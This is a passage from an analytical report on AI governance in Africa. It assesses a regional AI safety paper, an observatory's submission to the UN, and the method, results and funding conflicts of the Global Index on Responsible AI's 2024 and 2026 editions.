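| Subject | Reported so far | Expected or feared |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | OpenAI banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments about Ghana's presidential election | AI propaganda swaying voters in fragile democracies |
| Surveillance | Ugandan police said facial recognition helped them arrest more than 836 suspects | Governments using the cameras against their opponents |
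| Crime | Ghanaian fraudsters used deepfakes to pose as relatives in mobile money scams | Criminals using AI coding tools to break into government websites |
| Online speech | Meta's moderation system wrongly flagged posts 77% of the time in the Middle East and North Africa in 2020 | Imported models working badly across African languages and cultures |
| Work | A chatbot at the telecoms company MTN affected the number of call centre staff | Large losses of outsourced and entry-level jobs |
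| Environment | A dump in Accra receives an estimated 15,000 tons of electronic waste | AI hardware adding to the waste, and data centres competing for scarce water |

The reported examples vary in quality. OpenAI's ban shows that someone tried to influence Ghanaians, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their vote. The Ugandan figure comes from the police, and an arrest is not necessarily a harm. The waste in Accra is real, but the paper gives no estimate of how much of it comes from AI.

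Some of their other examples have little to do with AI, such as the Nigerian government's request for access to Twitter so that it could delete posts, and false rumours about Covid-19 and Ebola. These show that censorship and misinformation are serious problems in Africa, which is relevant if AI makes both easier, but they are not evidence of harm from AI. They also doubt that language models can do reliable mathematics, citing a study from 2024, but models have improved so much since then that this concern is out of date.

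The paper is better supported when it describes missing institutions. No African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, and Kenya was the only African member of the international network of such institutes. Africa also hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes it hard for local researchers to run large tests of leading models. But 36 African countries had data protection laws and 39 had laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, which Segun and colleagues think governments could build on.

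The paper's best-known finding is that only 11 of 41 African countries (26.8%) showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. This figure comes from the Center's own Index, whose researchers collected the evidence between November 2021 and November 2023. It was therefore nearly two years old when the paper came out and did not reflect later developments such as South Africa's 2024 policy framework.

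The threshold for counting a country as active was also low. Kenya was the only country with evidence in all three of the Index's categories: government frameworks, government actions and work by others, such as civil society. But the main Kenyan document the paper describes is a digital plan that calls for a future AI strategy to make systems safe. The 26.8% figure could therefore understate how many countries are active now and overstate how many could test a dangerous system.

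### The five-part plan

Segun and colleagues want governments to base AI safety policy on human rights, with strong legal safeguards and a say for the communities affected. They propose an African AI Safety Institute that would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and secure enough computing power to evaluate leading foreign models. They also recommend public education through free courses, school lessons and campaigns against misinformation.

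The fourth is an early warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with benchmarks (standard tests) in more than 25 African languages. The last is an annual African Union forum on AI safety, with an initial mandate of at least ten years. It would publish a yearly report on risks and incidents, draft model regulations and negotiate as a bloc with technology companies. The Continental AI Strategy had already called for an annual conference, so this proposal mainly adds detail.

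The language benchmarks seem especially worthwhile. A company in California has little commercial reason to check whether its model gives dangerous advice in Oromo, and African researchers could run many such tests without a supercomputer. Collective bargaining also makes sense, because most African countries are too small as markets to get much from a large company on their own.

The early warning system is riskier. It would scan social media, messaging and radio for malicious content in real time so that authorities could act on the warnings. But according to the paper, many African leaders do not have a record of tolerating opposition. A government could use a system built to catch disinformation to find its critics, and the paper does not explain who would control it. The paper's human rights principles are meant to prevent such abuse, but they would be weak protection once the system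 existed.

The paper also gives no budget, but the Center has since won a multi-year AI4D grant for some related work. It used the grant to set up the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the University of Cape Town. Adams and Jonathan Shock, another of the paper's authors, lead the Hub. The Center counts it as its third major AI4D project, separate from the Observatory and the Index.

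The Hub does research, training and policy work. In one project, its researchers meet with community organisations to build a register of the harms AI does to women and girls. The project is smaller than the continental institute proposed in the paper, but by recording actual cases it could fill one of the paper's main gaps.

### The *Data & Policy* articles

The Observatory has also tried to build up African scholarship on AI. It led sessions on AI, ethics and policy in Africa at the Data for Policy conference in London in July 2024. Nine papers followed that December in a special collection of *Data & Policy*, an open-access Cambridge University Press journal.

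Segun and colleagues cite two articles that the journal published in 2024, probably as part of this collection. In one, Segun asks whether AI endangers certain African ethical values. The other, by Salami, is about digital colonialism. According to Segun and colleagues, Salami argues that automated credit scoring could entrench financial exclusion if it ignores the informal ways many Africans earn and trade.

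A market trader may earn a steady income but have no payslips or history of bank loans. If a lender's model is trained mainly on formal records, it will rate her as a bad risk, and without a loan she can't build the record she needs. This is a good reason to examine such systems, but measuring how often it happens would require data on loan decisions and repayments. AI could also help her if a lender uses mobile money records that a traditional bank would ignore.

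### What the Observatory asked the UN to do

The UN invited written submissions for its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for July 2026. The African Observatory on Responsible AI consulted 44 people and sent in a long list of requests. Among the most specific were:

- a global fund for computing power in poorer countries, particularly fragile states;
- "redlines" based on human rights, ideally in a global convention;
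- a worldwide system of redress for people harmed by AI;
- procedures for shutting down AI tools that fail to respect rights;
- travel money for participants from poorer regions, and public records of whose views shaped the final decisions.

The Observatory also asked the UN to avoid "granular, prescriptive rules" and to collect good practices and flexible policies that countries could adapt. In the same submission, it asked the UN to mandate enforceable minimum standards. These requests are compatible if the UN sets a few firm limits and leaves the rest to governments, but the submission doesn't specify what the limits should be.

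Fourteen of the people consulted worked for the Center, four for Meta and one for Google. Two were officials of African governments, from Uganda and Somalia. The Observatory asked the UN to address monopoly and market dominance, so Meta and Google don't seem to have dictated the result. But the submission recommends a study of AI governance in Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye that the Center did for Meta. It describes the study as the Observatory's own and doesn't mention Meta's role. The study may be sound, but UN officials should have been told that Meta was involved.

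### Where the studies agree

The four kinds of work agree most clearly on public education. Namibia's assessment, the safety paper and the Observatory's UN submission all call for it, and the South African survey gives the best evidence that people need it. But none of them tests whether teaching people about AI makes them harder to deceive or better able to defend their rights.

The studies also found that African countries have more policies than they have the means to carry out. In its UN submission, the Observatory says that initiatives start from nothing, run out of money and collapse, and that promising AI projects rarely get past the pilot stage. Onunwa and Shehu used their own scoring method and reached a similar conclusion about strategies without budgets.

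That outside support is valuable because the Center's publications are not independent of one another. Junck, Adams and Adeleke all worked on the survey and the safety paper and took part in the UN consultation, so where these documents agree, it is partly because the same people wrote them.

The biggest gap in this research is that nobody has yet estimated how many Africans have lost money, work or freedom because of AI. The survey measured what people know and think, the assessments examined laws and institutions, and the safety paper collected examples of harm.

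## The Global Index on Responsible AI

The Index is the Center's other main project. Researchers in more than 130 countries look for laws, policies and activities meant to make AI more responsible, and the Center converts what they find into a score out of 100 for each country.

Adams launched the Index in December 2021, while she worked at the think tank Research ICT Africa. According to Freight News' *New index measures responsible use of AI*, she launched it with Buti Manamela, a South African deputy minister, at a side event of President Joe Biden's Summit for Democracy. IDRC paid for the project. The Observatory also began at Research ICT Africa at about the same time, and both moved to the Center together in 2024.

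The Observatory and the Index are still separate projects, and the Global Center on AI Governance reports on them separately as its "flagship" projects. IDRC and FCDO now fund both, and Adams and Adeleke lead both. Leah Junck, who led the Observatory's survey of South Africans, co-wrote both editions of the Index. Paul Plantinga, whom the HSRC lists as a leader of its own Observatory project, was a reviewer of the first edition.

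### The first edition

The Center published the first edition in June 2024. IDRC says it funded the work with Global Affairs Canada (the Canadian foreign ministry) and USAID, with French support through the Paris Peace Forum. According to *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2024), one researcher in each of 138 countries, 41 of them African, answered a survey of 1,862 questions about the period from November 2021 to November 2023.

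The survey covered 19 thematic areas in three dimensions: human rights, governance and capacities. In each area, researchers looked for government frameworks (laws, policies, strategies and guidelines), government actions, and work by non-state actors such as universities, charities and companies. The Center then adjusted the results using World Bank and Freedom House data on matters such as corruption and free expression, so that a law would count for less in a badly governed country.

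Frameworks and actions together made up 80% of the final score, and non-state actors made up 20%. The scores in IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results* (2024) are consistent with weights of 40% each for frameworks and actions.

South Africa ranked first in Africa. Pan African Visions (2024) reports its scores as 3.26 for government frameworks, 31.50 for government actions and 68.53 for non-state actors, with a total of 27.16. The weighted scores add up to 27.61, so the published total probably has two digits swapped. Non-state actors contributed about half of the 27.61 points, and government frameworks contributed just over one point.

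The Netherlands ranked first in the index. Only 39% of countries had a national AI strategy, and 35 countries had a framework for redress when AI harms someone. Thirty-three had a framework on workers' rights, but only seven of those were enforceable laws. Countries did best on international cooperation, where many could cite their adoption of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. All 193 UNESCO members had adopted it, so this evidence did little to distinguish countries.

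### How the second edition works

Adams and her co-authors had promised annual editions until 2030, but the second took two years. The Center released it in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria. FCDO had joined IDRC as a main funder, and USAID was no longer a funder. The Canadian government and the Inter-American Development Bank gave smaller amounts. The new edition covers 135 countries, 39 of them African, and the period from November 2023 to September 2025.

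The Center advertised "100,000+ data points" in its annual report, but *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reports 68,138. The higher figure may include answers that reviewers later rejected, but the Center has not explained the difference.

Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, set out the revised method. There are now five dimensions: the inclusion of marginalised groups, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, safety and public trust, and the government's own use of AI. Each counts equally and combines three pillars:

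- AI policy (60%) has 17 indicators, such as children's rights and public procurement. Researchers record government frameworks and initiatives for each.
- Civil society engagement (10%) has five indicators, one per dimension. Universities and companies no longer have a place of their own here.
- Enabling conditions (30%) has 15 indicators from outside datasets, such as the rule of law, cybersecurity and the affordability of phones.

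A country can earn up to 22 points on each AI policy indicator, with up to 16 for frameworks and up to 6 for government initiatives. A binding law earns 12 points for its type, a guideline 7 and a draft 1. The other 4 framework points depend on the framework's scope, public consultation, provisions for carrying it out and coverage of the topic. Each initiative earns 2 points. The Center rescales the total to run from 0 to 100.

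If a country has two frameworks on a topic, the Center averages their scores, so a government with a strong law can lower its score by adding a weak guideline.

The final step is a penalty for governments that use AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights or democracy, such as mass biometric surveillance. The multiplier is 0.96 for one documented case, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more. The full formula is:

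Score = (0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions) × penalty multiplier

Kenya scored 38.24 on AI policy, 23.20 on civil society and 53.05 on enabling conditions. After weighting, these contribute 22.94, 2.32 and 15.92 points, for a raw score of 41.18. Kenya had one documented case of unacceptable use, so the Center multiplied the raw score by 0.96, which lowered it to 39.53.

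A coordinator or regional supervisor checks each country's answers for gaps, a global reviewer assesses the evidence and scoring, and a central team compares countries for consistency. The researchers work from sources in national languages and archive what they find.

### What the second edition found

The average country scored about 35 out of 100. Adams and her co-authors think the main problem is that governments adopt frameworks without carrying them out. Where a framework covered a topic, researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases overall and 45% of cases in the Global South, the report's term for developing economies.

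Governments also prefer easy kinds of implementation. Seventy countries had run training courses or workshops, but only 28 had set up independent oversight bodies and 22 had monitoring and evaluation systems. Similarly, 72 countries had frameworks on retraining workers, but only 39 had frameworks protecting them.

Governments were much more willing to regulate other people's AI than to disclose their own. Although 58% of countries had a framework on transparency, the highest figure for any topic, only 18% required disclosure of the government's own systems. Researchers found credible evidence of unacceptable government uses of AI in 35 countries, and more than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance.

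The number of topics covered by frameworks grew proportionally faster in developing countries than in richer ones. Among the topics that the Center could compare across editions, the average rose from 2.5 to 4.7 in developing countries and from 8.2 to 11.1 in richer ones. But 78% of the frameworks in developing countries were non-binding, compared with 42% in richer ones. Developing countries accounted for nine of the 76 new cases of enforceable protection since the first edition. The European Union's AI Act accounted for 51, because the Center credits it to each member state.

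The Center accepts international rules only if they are binding within a country, so the African Union's Continental AI Strategy should not raise a member country's score until that country writes it into its own laws or policies.

### African results

Africa had the lowest average score of any region, at 22. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, six of the 39 African countries in the index scored above the global average: Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco. The table shows these six and three others. The range shows how much each country's rank varies when the Center changes its statistical choices, leaving out the most extreme results.

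| Country | World rank | Range | Score | AI policy | Civil society | Enabling conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 38 | 36–46 | 45.93 | 51.18 | 26.94 | 41.76 |
| Egypt | 48 | 39–48 | 41.26 | 39.97 | 40.42 | 44.14 |
| Kenya | 50 | 50–59 | 39.53 | 38.24 | 23.20 | 53.05 |
| Ghana | 56 | 54–62 | 38.43 | 36.28 | 13.98 | 56.20 |
| Benin | 59 | 53–62 | 37.01 | 35.79 | 17.78 | 45.85 |
| Morocco | 63 | 54–63 | 35.62 | 29.39 | 22.56 | 52.41 |
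| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 | 29.68 | 10.81 | 43.73 | 62.72 |
| Liberia | 122 | 120–123 | 13.01 | 0 | 0 | 43.36 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135 | 4.04 | 0 | 2.05 | 12.77 |

No African country had adopted a framework requiring the government to disclose its algorithms, and only two had a framework protecting workers from the effects of AI. Fifteen had a framework on human oversight of AI, more than for any other topic. African governments had implemented about 66% of their frameworks on labour and skills but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability, probably because training courses are easier to run than inspectorates.

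South Africa fell from first in Africa to eleventh. Its government was still weak on policy, but the new method also lowered its rank. In 2024 South Africa was strongest on the non-state actors pillar, and the Center has since halved that pillar's weight and narrowed it to civil society. With other reasonable weights South Africa could rank as high as 48th worldwide, so its position depends heavily on a judgement about how much civil society and general conditions should matter.

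The Center's staff made that judgement by each dividing 100 points among the pillars for the first edition, and they kept the same basic priorities for the second. They gave civil society only 10%, partly because the data on it vary so much between countries. When the Center varies its assumptions, about a third of countries move more than ten places, though the ranks at the top and bottom of the table are steadier.

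### Laws on paper and people's lives

Adeleke and colleagues use public documents to record whether measures exist and what they contain, so a government that publishes a lot may score better than one that does the same work but publishes less. They acknowledge that they don't assess whether policies work or how AI affects human rights, so a high score does not show that a government treats people well.

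Under the formula, countries can earn more points for documents than for action. Government initiatives can add at most about 16 points to a country's final score, while enabling conditions can add 30. The Center also counts all initiatives equally, so a workshop earns the same two points as an independent regulator, even though Adams and her co-authors write that training courses are no substitute for lasting institutions.

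Much of a country's score can have nothing to do with AI. Liberia received no points for AI policy or civil society but scored 13 because of its general conditions. Somalia ranked below it despite scoring 9.6 on AI policy. Including general conditions is reasonable, since a good AI law is not much use without working courts, but a reader who sees Liberia above Somalia would naturally assume that Liberia had done more about AI.

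The method also doesn't distinguish good policies from bad ones very well. An adopted policy scores far more than a draft, and the Center does not score the quality of a policy's research. South Africa would probably have gained points if it had adopted a policy like its withdrawn draft, including the fictitious sources, during the study period.

The penalty for dangerous uses of AI is small. China's published scores imply that it received the maximum penalty, which lowered its score by less than five points and left it 42nd in the world. Adams and her co-authors concede that a country engaged in serious violations may still score well. They also recognise that abuses are easier to document where journalists and campaigners are free to investigate. Kenya, Ghana and Uganda were the only African countries penalised, but this does not show that the other 36 governments behaved better.

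Published criticism of the Index itself is hard to find. The AI Now Institute's *Reflections on South Africa's AI Industrial Policy* argues that AI rankings in general obscure the details of a country's progress and reflect the interests of the institutions that set the standards. Adeleke and colleagues accept the first point and advise people to read the scores alongside the evidence. They would presumably answer the second by saying that they take their standards from human rights law and UNESCO's recommendation, which governments from every region adopted. That is a fair answer for the choice of topics, but it doesn't justify any particular set of weights.

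### A comparison with Oxford's readiness index

The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes a Government AI Readiness Index, which ranks governments by how prepared they are to use AI in public services. In its 2023 edition, Mauritius came 61st in the world, Egypt 62nd and South Africa 77th. Within sub-Saharan Africa, Mauritius ranked first and South Africa second, according to ISS African Futures' *South Africa's AI dilemma*.

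Mauritius does much worse on the Center's Index, where it ranked 84th overall and 15th in Africa in 2026. It had the best enabling conditions on the continent but scored only 10.45 on AI policy and zero on civil society. The two indexes' editions are from different years, so some of the gap may reflect real change. But a government can also be well equipped to use AI while having few rules to protect people from it, and such a country would rightly rank differently on the two indexes.

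Onunwa and Shehu rank Egypt and Ethiopia at the top of the 20 African countries they studied. The Center also puts Egypt at the top but ranks Ethiopia ninth in Africa. Ethiopia ranks sixth on AI policy alone, but weak enabling conditions and a civil society score below one lower its overall rank. The two studies therefore differ less on policy than in their overall rankings.

### Comparing 2024 with 2026

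In November 2025, the Global Center on AI Governance promised in its *Open Call* (2025) that the second edition would include "time-series comparisons". It has provided some, but none of overall scores. Adeleke and colleagues warn that a change in a country's score may come from the new method, and they compare only matching kinds of evidence, such as whether a country has a framework on children's rights.

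The warning applies to Georgia, whose score rose from 17.83 in 2024 to 32.43 in 2026. Enabling conditions contributed 19.67 points of the 2026 score, whereas in 2024 the Center used such conditions only to adjust the other results. South Africa's score also rose, from 27.61 to 29.68, even though the country lost its lead in Africa.

### FCDO's yardstick

FCDO judges AI4D by how many countries improve their scores, a comparison the Center advises against. In its April 2025 review, FCDO used the first edition as the baseline and expected to report a good result in 2026/27. That choice was understandable because the Center had not yet published the new method, but FCDO should not now count South Africa's two extra points as a success.

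Even if the scores were comparable, the measure would be circular, because AI4D funds both the Index and the policy work meant to raise the scores. The Observatory, the African Union Development Agency and three policy hubs all receive money for that work. FCDO also lists the release of the first edition among the milestones AI4D has met, so the Index used to test the programme is also one of its products.

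This creates several risks. The Center has an interest in reporting improvement because its main funders want to see it. Its staff also advise governments whose policies they later help to score. Adeleke helped draft Nigeria's AI strategy and is the first author of the scoring method under which Nigeria now leads Africa. Grantees who know the scoring rules could also steer governments towards steps that earn points, such as quickly adopting a broad strategy, even when a slower reform would do more good.

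A subtler problem is that AI4D's grantees could raise their countries' scores directly. The Center counts research organisations as part of civil society, so a grantee's project on AI and gender could earn points for its country even if the government did nothing. Someone could use the published data to check how often this happens.

There is no evidence that the Center has inflated a score. South Africa scored badly on policy, even though the Center is based there and three of its staff joined the government's working group on AI strategy. According to FCDO, AI4D grantees helped to draft six national strategies: Nigeria's, Kenya's, Ghana's, Senegal's, South Africa's and Uganda's. Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana are among Africa's top four, but Uganda ranks 107th in the world. The pattern could mean that AI4D's help works, or that the programme chose countries already making progress.

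The best safeguard is that the Center publishes its survey data, scoring program and handbook for researchers, so a sceptic can recalculate any score and challenge the evidence behind it. The Center has also shown that it will correct mistakes publicly, apologising in July 2024 for an inaccurate map in the first edition. Governments had no say in whether the Center included them.

The outside review is weaker than it appears. Seven experts advised on the second edition, including David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute and Chinasa T. Okolo, who had worked on the African Union Development Agency's white paper, but the Center kept the final say on the method. Adeleke and colleagues also describe an "independent statistical pre-audit" without naming the auditor. The main report thanks Daniela Benavente, a co-author of the method, for her statistical review of the Index. If she carried out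 the audit, it was expert but not really independent.

Even with these safeguards, FCDO could not tell whether AI4D caused an improvement. Frameworks spread across the developing world between the two editions, so many countries would probably have improved without the programme. A better test would compare countries where AI4D works with similar countries where it doesn't, using only the evidence that matches across editions. Someone outside the programme would do the analysis. The third edition will cover evidence up to September 2027. If the Center keeps the same method and publishes before AI4D's second phase ends in March 2029, FCDO could also compare overall scores fairly.
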